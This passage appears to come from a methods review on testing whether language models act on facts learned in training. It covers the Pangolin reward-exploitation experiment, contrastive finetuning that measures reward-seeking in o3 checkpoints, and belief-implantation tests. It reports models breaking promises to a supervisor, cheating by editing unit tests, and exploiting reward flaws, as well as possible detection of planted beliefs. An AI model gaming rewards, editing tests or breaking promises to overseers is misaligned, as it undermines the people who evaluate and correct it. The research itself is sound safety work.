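½[*q*₈₀ + (1 − *q*₇₀)] = ½ + ½(*q*₈₀ − *q*₇₀)

Any preference that both kinds share cancels out. The margin above 50% is half the difference between the two kinds, so an accuracy of 55% corresponds to a 10-point effect. The accuracy may also be low because the models learned stronger biases than the data contained. When predicting flips, they put the chance for an 80% coin above 90%. A model that learned the wrong value can answer wrongly even if it has no trouble using what it learned.

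Comparing values was also useful when there was no other name to ask about. In a task with unnamed functions, each run used two functions from a set of five, and the model had to say which two. The baseline was how often the models chose a given pair overall, whatever their training data.

For Pangolin, the equivalent would be to train several copies, each on a different language. This would control for a general preference for German, the effect of the name and the amount of text, but not for word association, because a copy that had merely linked "Pangolin" to "French" would also answer in French.

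### Removing the fact before training by reward

Berglund and colleagues tested whether descriptions can lead a model to exploit a flaw in its reward. They first finetuned LLaMA-7B on 300 paraphrased descriptions of each of ten chatbots, including one called Pangolin, and on 50 demonstrations for each of two chatbots other than Pangolin. To remove the fact being tested, they finetuned a control copy on the same texts without the 300 descriptions of Pangolin. Those descriptions made up just under 10% of the corpus, and the researchers did not replace them.

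In the second stage, reinforcement learning, each copy played Pangolin and wrote one-sentence film reviews. The prompts were in English and never mentioned German. The reward for a review *y* was

*R*(*y*) = sentiment(*y*) + 10 · german(*y*)

The first term is a classifier's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the chance that the review is positive. The second is 10 if the review is in German and 0 otherwise. A glowing English review therefore gets at most 1, while any German review gets at least 10.

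The researchers repeated the first stage with five random seeds for each condition, then ran the second stage ten times from each resulting model. That makes 50 runs with the Pangolin descriptions and 50 without. They also did ten runs from the original LLaMA-7B.

| | With the Pangolin descriptions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Reward after 500 training steps | 9.16 | 0.95 |
| Replies in German | 88% | Practically none |

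German replies contribute 0.88 × 10 = 8.8 to the first reward, leaving about 0.36 for sentiment. In the control runs, one German reply in a hundred would have added 0.1, so an average reward of 0.95 rules out a meaningful amount of German. The control models wrote more and more positive reviews, as the original LLaMA did.

The low sentiment score doesn't necessarily mean that the German reviews were negative. One that called a film fascinating and impressive scored only 0.333, perhaps because the classifier was trained on English reviews.

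The 300 texts clearly made the difference, but it is less clear which feature of them did so. Before the second stage, the control model had not been trained on any text that used "Pangolin" as a chatbot's name or paired the name with German. A simple association between "Pangolin" and "German" could therefore have produced the same result. A better control would have kept 300 texts about Pangolin but given it a different job, and described another chatbot as the one that speaks German.

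The second stage rewarded German heavily, so the 88% also doesn't estimate how often the descriptions alone make a model reply in German. Reinforcement learning strengthens outputs that the model tries. Suppose one copy initially uses German in one of every 100 replies, and another in one of every 100,000. In 10,000 replies, the first would get the large reward about 100 times, while the second would have a 90% chance of never getting it. The first could end near 88% and the second near zero, although they started about 1 percentage point apart. To measure Δ for the descriptions, one would compare the two copies before any reward. The team used the final scores to test whether descriptions help a model find a flaw that it would otherwise miss.

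Fifty runs are also fewer than they sound, because they come from only five independent finetunings. If *σ*_f is the spread between finetunings and *σ*_r is the spread between reinforcement-learning runs from the same finetuned model, the standard error of the average is

√(*σ*_f² / 5 + *σ*_r² / 50)

Adding reinforcement-learning runs shrinks only the second term. Berglund and colleagues report a standard error of 1.6 points for the 88%. If they treated all 50 runs as independent, and if all the variation came from the first stage, the true standard error would be more than three times as large, between 5 and 6 points. That is still small compared with a difference of 88 points, but the same mistake would be serious in an experiment with a difference of 10 points.

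### Checking that the model can do the task

A model may score low for reasons unrelated to the fact being tested. For example, a model that hasn't learned the calling code for Zimbabwe will fail as Aardvark even if it can recall Aardvark's job. The *in-context condition* checks for this by stating the fact in the prompt. For this condition, Berglund and colleagues used instructions such as "Answer the question in German".

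The researchers also included the in-context condition because larger models are better at following written instructions, so they might score higher on the chatbot test without being any better at using facts from training. The gap between the in-context scores and the scores from training alone was wider for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model than for the 6.7-billion-parameter one, but the ratio between the two scores followed no consistent pattern.

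Dividing the model's score when the fact comes from training by its score when the fact is in the prompt gives the rate of retrieval, provided the model uses the fact equally well in both cases and always fails without it. Suppose it retrieves the fact with probability *r* and, once it has the fact, does the job with probability *c*. Then it scores *rc* when the fact comes from training and *c* when the fact is in the prompt, so the ratio is *r*. Under these assumptions, scores of 20% and 80% would mean the model retrieved the fact a quarter of the time.

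This breaks down if the model can succeed without the fact. With success rate *b* in that case, the score from training is

*rc* + (1 − *r*)*b*

In a test with five options, *b* might be 20%. A model that retrieves nothing then scores 20%, and dividing by 80%, as before, gives 0.25 when the right answer is 0. Subtracting *b* from both scores before dividing fixes this, but other problems remain.

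- **Averaging over jobs.** Suppose a model retrieves one description 20% of the time and always does that job correctly, and always retrieves another but does that job correctly only 10% of the time. Its average scores are 15% from training and 55% in context. The ratio is 27%, but the average rate of retrieval is 60%.
- **Different prompts.** "Answer the question in German" is an order. "Pangolin answers in German" is a description, and a model may recall it without acting on it. The ratio would count this as a failure of retrieval. Writing the description itself in the prompt, with the same question after it, would make the comparison fairer.
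- **Different models.** Berglund and colleagues measured the in-context scores on the original models and the other scores on finetuned ones. Finetuning may have changed how well the model does the job.

The in-context score isn't a reliable ceiling for the finetuned score. Treutlein and colleagues tried putting up to 200 training examples in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of finetuning on them, and didn't let the model write out its reasoning. Averaged over the questions in each task, this did worse than finetuning in all five tasks, and in the city task it did no better than the baseline. Dividing the finetuned score by the in-context score would have given a ratio above 1, which makes no sense as a rate of retrieval. The prompts contained evidence for the fact but didn't state it, so the model also had to work it out. They had also chosen their tasks to show what finetuning could do.

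Using the in-context condition as a filter is safer. The experimenter can drop the jobs that the model fails even when the fact is in its context, then report Δ for the rest. The filter should use different test questions from the final measurement, or lucky answers will influence which jobs are kept.

### Three ways to supply a false fact

The in-context condition has a further weakness with newer models, which may follow a statement in the prompt without believing it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, by Sutradhar and Roger, compares three ways to supply a false fact.

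| | Is the fact in the test prompt? | What the model trained on |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | Yes | Nothing extra |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | Yes | Documents about many other facts, each with its fact in a tag at the start |
| Ordinary SDF | No | Documents about this fact |

Only ordinary SDF tests out-of-context use. Prompt-conditioned SDF is meant to produce the same behaviour in a single model by teaching it to treat whatever is in the tag as its own knowledge. The main experiments used Qwen3-8B. For ordinary SDF, the researchers finetuned 25 copies of it, one for each fact in the test.

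An answer counted as belief only if the model acted on the fact and never named the prompt as the source, even in its chain of thought. By this standard, plain prompting scored close to zero on questions that required using the fact, because the original model nearly always mentioned that the information came from the prompt. Prompt-conditioned SDF did nearly as well as ordinary SDF on questions about consequences and on rough numerical estimates, except for events dated after the model's pretraining. Ordinary SDF was clearly better when users challenged the claim.

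The standard isn't equally hard for all three methods, because a model that learned the fact from documents has no prompt to cite. Whether an experimenter should count the citations depends on the question being studied. In a smaller experiment, the original model acted on 30% of the false facts in the tag, but on only 8% without citing the prompt. After training on documents about 40 other facts, these rates were 57% and 32%. The gain is similar either way (27 and 24 points), but the baseline is much lower when citations are excluded. Prompt-conditioned SDF got the larger Qwen3.6-27B to act on about 90% of the facts, but on no more than 20% without citing the prompt.

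Sutradhar and Roger also used reinforcement learning to discourage citations. This raised the belief score on several tests, but they warn that the model may have learned to stop mentioning the prompt without believing the fact any more than before. A higher score is weaker evidence of belief when training has rewarded the model for doing well on the same measurement.

A prompt condition also needs its own baseline. An early version, trained only on documents, scored at most 0.57 with the fact in the tag, but it also made false claims at a rate of at least 0.56 without the tag. If those two figures are comparable, the tag had almost no effect. The researchers added ordinary questions and true facts to the training data to prevent false claims when the tag was absent.

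The results for situational knowledge are less encouraging. In early trials with scenarios designed to provoke misbehaviour, putting a fact in the tag did not clearly work better than putting it in an ordinary system prompt. Small models often acted as though they believed the ordinary prompt too. For facts about the model's own situation, Sutradhar and Roger claim only that behaviour changed, since a model merely going along with a statement could behave the same way.

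### Grading errors

All these comparisons assume that the grader marks both copies equally well. Suppose it accepts a share *s* of the correct answers and, by mistake, a share *f* of the wrong ones. A model that is right with probability *p* then appears to score *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*), and the measured effect is

Δ_measured = (*s* − *f*)(*p*₁ − *p*₀)

A grader that accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones reduces a real effect of 20 points to a measured effect of 16. If these two rates are the same for both copies of the model, the grader can't create an effect where there is none.

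The grader's error rate may differ between the original and finetuned copies, because finetuning can produce new kinds of wrong answer. In the first chatbot experiment, the average score rose from 2% to 6%, which Berglund and colleagues attribute to noisy scoring of a single job. For one job to raise the average by 4 points, its own score has to rise by 28. With 100 questions per job, chance alone would rarely produce such a jump. More likely, the finetuned model gave some new kind of answer that the grader wrongly accepted. The job may have been Albatross's, which was to give incorrect answers, since the team found these the hardest to grade automatically. Reading a sample of answers from both copies, without knowing which copy wrote them, would reveal such errors.

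Labels that allow only success or failure are also a problem, because some answers are neither. Pangolin might greet the user in German and continue in English. Sutradhar and Roger's main grader could label an answer as fitting the false claim, fitting the truth, or ambiguous. Suppose that, out of 100 answers each, the trained copy gives 30 successes and 20 ambiguous answers, and the control gives 10 successes and 5 ambiguous answers. The effect is 20 percentage points if ambiguous answers count as failures and 35 if they count as successes. Reporting the shares of successes, failures and ambiguous answers lets readers see how much the effect depends on that choice.

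Leaving answers out can have a similar effect. For open questions about the hidden cities, Treutlein and colleagues excluded refusals from the total. That is reasonable when refusals are rare, but a model that refuses 90 of 100 questions and answers 6 of the other 10 correctly would score 60%.

### How many finetuning runs

More test questions can't make up for too few finetuning runs. If scores from runs with different seeds have a standard deviation of 5 points, a 95% confidence interval for their mean extends about 12 points either side with three runs, 6 with five, and 4 with ten. The interval for three runs is so wide partly because three results give a poor estimate of the standard deviation.

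Berglund and colleagues used three runs for their main chatbot scores, all with the same finetuning texts, so their error bars include variation from the random seed but not from the choice of paraphrases. In the city task, Treutlein and colleagues did ten runs, each with new names for the hidden cities, new wordings and a different set of known cities. This probably makes the results vary more, but the variation is a better guide to what would happen if someone else wrote the training data.

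## Training two copies on opposite facts

Developers usually set up a grader to reward the behaviour they want, so a model that aims to score well will mostly act like one that aims to do what its developers want. Højmark and colleagues try to tell the two apart by changing what a model believes the grader rewards and checking whether its behaviour changes to match. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour changes in this way. They mainly study four *checkpoints*, or saved copies, of o3 from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capability and included no safety training.

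The experimenters make *contrastive pairs* from each checkpoint. Each pair is two copies of the checkpoint, finetuned on matched corpora that state opposite facts. Because both copies are trained on thousands of documents about graders, any general effect of that training should appear in both.

### Stating the preference in the prompt

Writing the grader's preference into the prompt would take far fewer resources than training two copies. The researchers tried this, though they worried that a model might disbelieve the claim or treat it as a test. They added a note to short Python problems stating that the grader preferred one coding style and another party preferred the opposite, then swapped the preferences and measured how much the model's style changed. The models often ignored the note, so the researchers also had to tell them in the prompt to think about each party's preferences.

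This version passed a basic check, since a model wrote in one party's style when the prompt ordered it to please that party above all. Without the order, both the earliest and the latest o3 checkpoints favored the grader, but this tendency didn't grow consistently with training. With the note in the user's message, the gap between the two copies rose from 56 points at the early checkpoint to 69 at the late one when users opposed the grader, and fell from 50 to 48 when OpenAI's leadership did. With the note in either of the other two parts of the prompt, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps.

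The results for GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, were even less stable. With the note in the user's message, it favoured the grader over the two opponents by 19 and 40 points. When the prompt also included a line suggesting that the task contained a "subtle bug", it favoured the opponents over the grader by 9 and 5 points. Such a line tends to make models think about whether they are in a test.

The GPT-5.5 result is a good reason to distrust the prompt version, and the missing trend in o3 is a weaker reason. Højmark and colleagues count the missing trend as a failure because they expected reward-seeking to grow and because their document method finds that it does. The second reason assumes that the document method is right. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which alone could shrink its gaps. The document method therefore needs independent evidence.

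### When one preference spreads to everyone

At first the researchers taught models one party's preference at a time. They tested this on models they had already trained to please a particular party, so they knew what the result should be. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership should respond to documents about what the leadership wants, and much less to documents about EU law. But its behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents described.

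The models' written reasoning shows why. One model had learned about a fictional EU regulation that requires *list comprehensions*, a compact way to build a list in Python. (The usual alternative is a for-loop, which adds items one by one.) It reasoned that OpenAI's leadership would want to comply with the regulation, so it wrote comprehensions. Højmark and colleagues call this *belief transfer*: the model learns what one party prefers and infers that another party prefers it too.

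Belief transfer can be reasonable. A model whose only goal is to help its user might infer that users like a style the grader rewards. It would then write more comprehensions after learning about the grader, just as a reward-seeker would. The controls in the earlier sections can show that the learned fact affected the output, but not whether the model's goal was to please the user or the grader.

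*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, adds a simpler possibility. Training on thousands of documents about comprehensions may just make comprehensions more salient, so the model is more likely to use them when it writes code.

### Building a contrastive pair

The remedy is to give the other party the opposite preference. The steps are:

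1. Choose a style with two mutually exclusive options. The researchers used comprehensions or for-loops, single or double quotation marks, and catching errors or letting the program stop. None of these options is the correct one, so a model has little reason to switch except to suit somebody.
2. Choose two parties. The candidates were OpenAI's grader, the users of AI coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership and EU law.
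3. Finetune one copy on documents in which, say, the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops.
4. Finetune another copy on documents in which the grader prefers loops and users prefer comprehensions.
5. Give both copies the same programming tasks, without mentioning anyone's preference, and compare how often they write comprehensions.

The first copy can't easily infer that users like comprehensions, because half of its documents state the opposite. Salience should not cause a difference between the copies, since both were trained on equal amounts of text about both styles. Imitating the sample code in many of the documents would not cause one either, because each copy's documents contain comprehensions when they are about one party and loops when they are about the other.

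The EU law, an invented "Digital Code Clarity Act", serves as a comparison. A model is unlikely to recall it when writing a short Python function, so the researchers expected it to have less influence than the other three.

There are 24 corpora, one for each combination of four parties, three styles and two options per style. Each contains 4,600 documents and about 10.2 million tokens, and no two differ by more than 447 tokens. Nearly equal token counts keep any party from getting more training than another, and equal document counts keep any party from getting more varied training. The researchers also gave the corpora similar structure, tone, and numbers of facts and document types.

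Sets of documents that teach opposite facts don't always match closely. In Hu and colleagues' reward-hacking experiment at Anthropic, the documents describing Claude as prone to reward hacking totaled 149.9 million tokens, while those describing the opposite totaled 92.3 million. The team had added extra facts to the first set. A difference between the models trained on the two sets could therefore come partly from the amount and content of the extra text.

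A contrastive pair blocks belief transfer only to the party named in the documents as the grader's opponent. When that opponent is EU law or users, the documents contain nothing about what OpenAI's leadership wants, so a model loyal to the leadership might assume that it agrees with OpenAI's own grader. To rule out loyalty to the leadership and loyalty to users, the experimenter has to set the grader against each of them in separate tests. If the model sides with the grader in both, loyalty to either party is a poor explanation of its behavior.

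### Turning two rates into a gap

Because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move, Højmark and colleagues compare the two copies' log-odds, not just their rates:

Δ = logit(*R*₁) − logit(*R*₂), where logit(*R*) = ln(*R* / (1 − *R*))

*R*₁ is how often the style appears in the copy that learned that the grader prefers it, and *R*₂ is how often it appears in the copy that learned that the other party prefers it. A positive Δ means that the model favours the grader over the other party. Because the logit of 0% or 100% is infinite, each rate is estimated as (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2), where *k* is the number of responses with the style and *n* is the total number of responses. A style that never appears in 300 responses gets a rate of 0.33%.

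Another experiment applied the method to a more serious behavior, breaking a promise. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In the test, each copy needed a certain tool to finish a coding task, but first had to promise a supervisor never to use it. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise. The paper reports these rates but not the log-odds gaps, which are calculated from them.

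| o3 checkpoint | Learned that the grader rewards finishing | Learned that the grader rewards honesty | Gap in rates | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.21 |

For the late checkpoint the calculation is

ln(0.87 / 0.13) − ln(0.09 / 0.91) = 1.90 + 2.31 = 4.21

and for the early one

ln(0.40 / 0.60) − ln(0.24 / 0.76) = −0.405 + 1.153 = 0.75

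The odds of a broken promise were roughly 67 times as high in one late copy as in the other (*e*^4.21 ≈ 67). In the early pair, the ratio was about 2.

With about 300 responses per copy, a 95% interval runs from 3.7 to 4.7 for the late gap and from 0.4 to 1.1 for the early one. These intervals cover only variation between responses, because each copy comes from a single finetuning run. To see how much runs vary, the researchers repeated one coding-style finetuning five times on a smaller model, with an earlier version of their recipe. The rates fell within 4 points of each other at the end of training. With just over 200 responses per run, five identical models could easily differ by that much. However, any two of the five corpora shared over 80% of their documents, so completely new documents might produce more variation. That possibility makes the early gap of 16 points less certain, but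 it doesn't cast doubt on the late gap of 78 points.

### What a before-and-after comparison would have found

Most experiments in earlier sections compare a finetuned model with an untreated model or a control. Here, comparing the finetuned model with the untreated one would have been badly misleading.

At the early checkpoint, both copies broke the promise much less often than the untreated model. An experimenter who had trained only the copy that learned that the grader rewards finishing the task would have seen promise-breaking fall, and might have concluded that the model does the opposite of what the grader rewards. At the late checkpoint, the same experimenter would have seen almost no change, since the copy's rate of 87% was close to the untreated model's, and might have concluded that what the grader rewards doesn't affect the model's behavior.

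Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents lowered both rates by making honesty and promises more salient. A little algebra shows how the pair copes with this. Let *b* be the untreated model's log-odds of breaking the promise. The documents shift both copies by *c*, and the preferences they state add *u* in one copy and subtract *u* in the other. The two copies are then at

*b* + *c* + *u* and *b* + *c* − *u*

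and the gap is 2*u*, whatever *b* and *c* are. For the late checkpoint, *u* is about 2.1. The first copy ended up close to *b*, so *c* must be about −2.1. On this account two large effects cancelled, and the comparison with the untreated model would have missed both.

The rate may instead have stayed near 87% because the late model already assumed that graders reward finished tasks, so the documents saying this taught it little. In one published transcript, the model reasons that the unit tests will fail and that the grader will therefore fail it too. If it did already assume this, the low rate in the other copy would come from learning that the grader rewards honesty, plus the extra salience. The gap would still measure a difference that depends on who prefers what, but the split into *c* and *u* above would be wrong.

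Both preferences also affect *u*, which is the grader's influence minus the opponent's. A value near zero could mean that the model ignores both parties or that they influence it equally.

### Models with known preferences

Nobody knows in advance whom o3 is trying to please, so the researchers checked their method on models where they did know. They built three from gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each, they instructed the original model to serve that party and kept the runs in which it did. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning so that serving the party appeared to be its own goal, and finetuned on the rewritten runs.

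On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three models. For example, when users were the opponent, the two copies of the model trained to please the grader differed by 81 points in how often they used comprehensions. On three other sets of coding tasks, the method also identified the right party for the grader model and the leadership model.

It did worse with the model trained to please users. On those three sets of tasks, this model slightly favoured the grader over users on average. Højmark and colleagues blame the model rather than the method, for several reasons:

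- The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, so the training had to overcome that.
- OpenAI had trained the original model to put company policy above users' requests, and earlier versions of the user-pleasing model often fell back on this.
- It was the least faithful of the three to begin with. When asked directly, it named its own party 82% of the time, compared with 99% for the grader model and 94% for the leadership model.
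- In preliminary experiments, the lean towards the grader shrank as they added training data.

They also point out that, compared with the original model, training moved the gap towards users on all four sets of tasks.

These reasons are plausible, and the leadership model's results show that the method doesn't always favour the grader. But an experimenter who didn't know the answer would have reported that this model prefers the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. A change in the gap after training is more trustworthy than the gap's sign in a single model.

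All three were also easy cases, because their loyalties were explicit in their reasoning, as in "I want to maximize my user's satisfaction with this response". The researchers concede that a small amount of finetuning probably produces surface patterns rather than deep preferences.

A tougher check used two models trained by other people. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used reinforcement learning on coding tasks to train gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Both learned to cheat by editing the unit tests. A model that cheats like this should probably be more influenced by what a grader rewards, even in matters of style. The table shows the average gap in favour of the grader on comprehensions, across the three opponents.

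| | Before the reward-hacking training | After it |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models weren't just repeating a behavior they had learned from them. Redwood had also noticed that the training affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly than Kimi, which fits the sizes of the two increases. The promise-breaking tasks were an exception. Kimi's gaps there were small or negative, partly because it almost never caught errors in any condition, which left little to measure.

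In my view, this is the best evidence that the method measures something real, because the researchers didn't build these models or help decide how strongly each would seek reward.

### The trend during o3's training

For o3, the researchers finetuned 36 copies of each of the four checkpoints, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three styles and two directions. They gave every copy 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten of these sets put the model in an awkward situation, such as having to file a compliance report for an airline whose sensor readings all exceed the legal limit, but the researchers scored only the style of its code.

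The table shows their estimates of the probability that the gap grew between the earliest and the latest checkpoint. A value near 0 means the gap almost certainly shrank.

| Parties | All 14 sets | Short Python tasks | Ethical dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader and users | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.171 |
| Grader and leadership | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.886 |
| Grader and EU law | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Users and leadership | 0.623 | 0.129 | 0.079 |
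| Users and EU law | 0.980 | 0.430 | 0.485 |
| Leadership and EU law | 0.835 | 0.092 | 0.527 |

On average, the gap grew whenever the grader was one of the parties. The increase was less clear in some kinds of task, and the gap probably shrank against users on the ethical dilemmas.

A probability of 1.000 overstates the certainty, because the calculation includes only variation between responses. For each pair of parties and each checkpoint, all 14 sets of tasks use the same six finetuned copies, so one odd finetuning run would affect all 14. The three rows with the grader agree, which is more reassuring because they come from separate copies. But all the checkpoints come from a single reinforcement learning run, and another run might turn out differently.

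The gap between the grader and the leadership could have widened because the grader gained influence or because the leadership lost it. The rows without the grader help to show which happened. If only the leadership had lost influence, the gap between users and the leadership should also have widened, but it changed little. The remaining alternative is that users, the leadership and EU law all lost the same amount of influence, which seems unlikely because EU law probably had little to lose.

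In a forum post about the work, Højmark and colleagues also use these rows to argue that the documents did not simply make later checkpoints more inclined to follow any party described in them. That change, they argue, would have raised the gap for every pair.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because a general change could appear specific to the grader. Suppose the early checkpoint favours the grader by 1 unit of log-odds and favours users and the leadership equally. If a later checkpoint responds twice as strongly to everything it learned from the documents, the grader's gap doubles to 2 and the other gap stays at 0. The gap between users and EU law probably grew, which would also fit this explanation. So it matters whether later checkpoints make more use of the documents, whoever they are about.

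### Other explanations for the trend

Højmark and colleagues accept that this is part of the explanation, since the late checkpoint mentions the documents more often in its reasoning. To test whether it explains everything, they recalculated the gaps using only responses in which the model correctly recalled a party's preference and didn't misremember any. The gap still grew for all three pairs that included the grader, with a probability of at least 0.997.

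This check is less convincing than the number makes it look. On each of the ten added sets of tasks, the filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses, and on several it kept none. The few that remain may also be unusual, because if the early checkpoint rarely recalls the documents while coding, the responses in which it does might come from tasks that happen to resemble the documents. Comparing these few responses with the late checkpoint's much larger group is not the same as comparing two models that use the documents equally.

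The team ruled out some other explanations more easily. The gap was larger at the late checkpoint even among responses of similar length, so it did not grow only because late checkpoints reason longer and have more chances to remember something. Plain differences in rates gave the same trend as log-odds, which exaggerate small changes near 0% and 100%. The trend was also the same whether or not the team counted the garbled responses that finetuning made some copies produce.

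Believability is harder to rule out. As a model gains experience with graders, it might find it more plausible that they check coding style and less plausible that a company's executives care about quotation marks. It would then learn the grader's preference better than the executives', even if it were no more inclined to please the grader. The researchers asked the early and late checkpoints to rate how realistic the documents looked on a scale from 1 to 20. The late checkpoints' ratings were 0.2 to 0.9 points lower, with no clear bias against either the grader or the executives. The researchers call this weak evidence, because a model's rating of a document in its prompt may not reflect how much it would learn from that document in training.

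Graders may also be more closely associated with programming than users or executives are. As o3 became better at programming, its association between code and graders might have strengthened without any increase in its tendency to do what graders want. Højmark and colleagues propose, but haven't run, an experiment that sets the grader against PEP 8, the official Python style guide, which is at least as closely tied to code. They argue instead that the trend also appears in the tasks built around moral conflicts, but those tasks still ask for Python code, so they don't rule out this explanation.

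### What differs between the documents

Swapping the grader's and users' preferences between the two copies cancels out bias towards a style, but not bias towards the grader or the users. If a model already tends to write comprehensions, or its documents present them more attractively, this affects both copies. But if the documents about the grader are more persuasive than those about users, each copy will move towards the style its grader prefers, and the model will look reward-seeking.

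The four documents printed in full show how hard it is to match the parties in every respect. In the one about the grader, code with comprehensions passes 96% of quality checks, compared with about 81% for code in general. In the one about EU law, companies face fines of up to 4% of turnover. In the one about OpenAI's leadership, a transcript of a company meeting, managers credit double quotes with faster sales. A model could therefore respond to the kind of incentive as well as to the party offering it.

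The leadership document also states that 94% of the models' output already complies with the rule. The researchers meant to exclude such statements because they encourage imitation. If many of the leadership documents contained them, this would strengthen the leadership's side, so the true lean towards the grader would be larger than measured.

Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that such differences may bias the size of any single gap, but argue that they can't explain a change between checkpoints, since every checkpoint was trained on the same documents. That claim is slightly too strong, because the same documents can affect two checkpoints differently. The concern about believability is one example.

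### Side effects, null results and suspicious models

The researchers measured finetuned copies but drew conclusions about the original model, so they had to assume that the documents changed only the intended beliefs. They didn't test this assumption broadly, for example by comparing the original and finetuned models on many unrelated prompts. They also left out the ordinary web text and the marker that Slocum and colleagues used, because the models otherwise didn't recall the facts while coding. But Minder and colleagues found the strongest side effects in models trained without ordinary text.

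Some of the paper's results suggest that contrastive finetuning has side effects. The three models trained to please a party took that party's side in 67% to 72% of test scenarios before the finetuning and in 37% to 46% afterwards. Each still favoured its own party by a wide margin, but the procedure had weakened the tendency it was supposed to measure. The gpt-oss-120b model from Redwood had learned to cheat by editing test files, but after training on the documents it did this in only 2% of cases, no more often than the ordinary model. It still passed a deliberately impossible test more often than the ordinary model did (39% compared with 16%).

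If side effects of this kind weaken a model's preferences, they shrink the gap, which is a problem mainly when the gap is near zero. The researchers had to adjust their documents and training recipe many times before the method gave reliable results. They warn that a null result on a new model would be ambiguous, because the model might not be reward-seeking or the documents might not have worked on it. A model can also learn the facts but fail to recall them during the task. One safeguard would be to train a copy of the new model to please the grader and check that the same documents produce a large gap in that copy. A null result in the original would then be much stronger evidence that it is not reward-seeking.

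The approach also depends on models not noticing that the documents planted beliefs in them. The researchers had language models search about 80,000 responses for signs that a model suspected this, then read the most suspicious ones themselves. They found one real case, in which a reward-hacking model wondered whether what it had learned about the grader was "a red herring" but apparently went on believing it.

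A search like this finds only doubts that a model writes down, and the researchers didn't check how many of those it missed. They also didn't search the ten added sets of tasks. In a reply to a comment on their forum post, Højmark and colleagues say they expect that training on fake documents might stop working on more capable models, which would more easily detect claims that don't fit with everything else they have learned. They also think developers could probably train today's models to recognise planted facts. A developer who used this measurement to decide which models to keep might accidentally teach models to do this.

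## Recalling a fact and acting on it

Two copies trained on opposite facts will behave alike if neither retrieves those facts during the task. An experimenter who finds no difference therefore needs to check whether the copies learned the facts at all, usually by asking about them. In the chatbot experiment, the *recall test* would be to ask which language Pangolin speaks, and the *action test* would be to ask Pangolin about the weather. A model can pass or fail each test, so there are four possible outcomes.

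| Outcome | Which language does Pangolin speak? | What's the weather like? | What this supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls and acts | "German" | A German reply | The model learned the fact and may have used it | Whether the reply depended on the fact |
| Recalls only | "German" | An English reply | The model learned the fact | Whether it failed to think of the fact, couldn't do the job or had no reason to |
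| Acts only | "I don't know" | A German reply | Something made the model reply in German | Whether that was the fact, a word association or a general shift |
| Neither | "I don't know" | An English reply | Very little | Whether the model never learned the fact or both tests missed it |

A model can pass the recall and action tests for unrelated reasons. It might name German because it learned the fact, but reply in German because finetuning pushed all its replies toward German, so a control model is still necessary. A model can also act on what it learned without being able to recall it. Wang and colleagues trained a model to take risks when it saw a trigger. It did so reliably but couldn't report that it had a trigger, although it had learned the behavior from examples rather than from a description.

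The two tests use different prompts, so each outcome describes how a model handles a fact across separate replies. Suppose a model learns 100 facts, recalls 80 of them and acts on 30. The number it both recalls and acts on could be anything from 10 to 30. If it is 10, then 20 of the model's 30 successes on the action test involve facts it can't state, and something other than the facts may be producing those successes. Experimenters should therefore report the outcome for each fact as well as the two averages.

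### Small models that recall but don't act

Berglund and colleagues gave their chatbot models both tests. For recall, they used 50 prompts that the models had not seen in finetuning and searched the replies for keywords from the descriptions. With enough training data, even the smallest models reached the best possible score. They improved much less at acting on the descriptions. Larger models needed less data to learn either skill.

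If a model recalls nearly every fact, nearly all its failures to act are cases where it recalls the fact but does not act on it ("recalls only"). Poor memorisation therefore probably did not cause the small models' low scores in the main experiment. Some of the shortfall reflects lower ability at the jobs themselves, since smaller models also did worse when the instruction was in the prompt.

The keyword search is a lenient test, because a model that had learned only to produce "German" after "Pangolin" would pass it. Other recall tests can be too strict. Berglund and colleagues found that a model finetuned on the sentence "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" does not give his name after "The mayor of Icardsville in 2014 was called". Similarly, a model could know that Pangolin speaks German but fail when asked which chatbot speaks German. Unless the experimenter has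 asked in both directions, a wrong answer is weak evidence that the model never learned the fact.

The experiment with two conflicting news outlets measured only recall, so it can't show whether a model also acts on what it recalls.

### Testing an implanted belief

Slocum and colleagues used a much wider range of tests. They implanted 24 false claims of varying plausibility, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, and compared three methods: SDF, a persuasive system prompt (the best of 20 candidates), and AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit edits a model's weights directly to replace one association with another, such as 350°F with 450°F as the temperature for baking a cake. The table shows how the tests apply to the cake claim.

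| Test | Example | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | What temperature is best for a cake? | State the claim |
| Challenge | The same question, after a warning that its finetuning was false | Keep stating the claim |
| Consequence | What heat safety rules does a commercial bakery need? | Reason from the claim |
| Rough estimate | How much does a bakery spend on maintaining equipment? | Reason from the claim |
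| Task | Write code for a smart oven | Act on the claim |
| Probe | A simple classifier reads the model's activations | Only process a statement of the claim |

Only the oven task clearly measures action. The questions about consequences and estimates show that the model does more than repeat the claim, but it is still answering questions about the world.

SDF and prompting both led models to use most of the claims in tasks and in indirect reasoning, while AlphaEdit mostly failed to. SDF models usually kept to the claim when told to reason from first principles, when asked to find errors in a text that asserted it, and when another model argued against it for four turns. Prompted models often gave it up under these challenges, so a model that acts on a claim may still drop it as soon as someone questions it.

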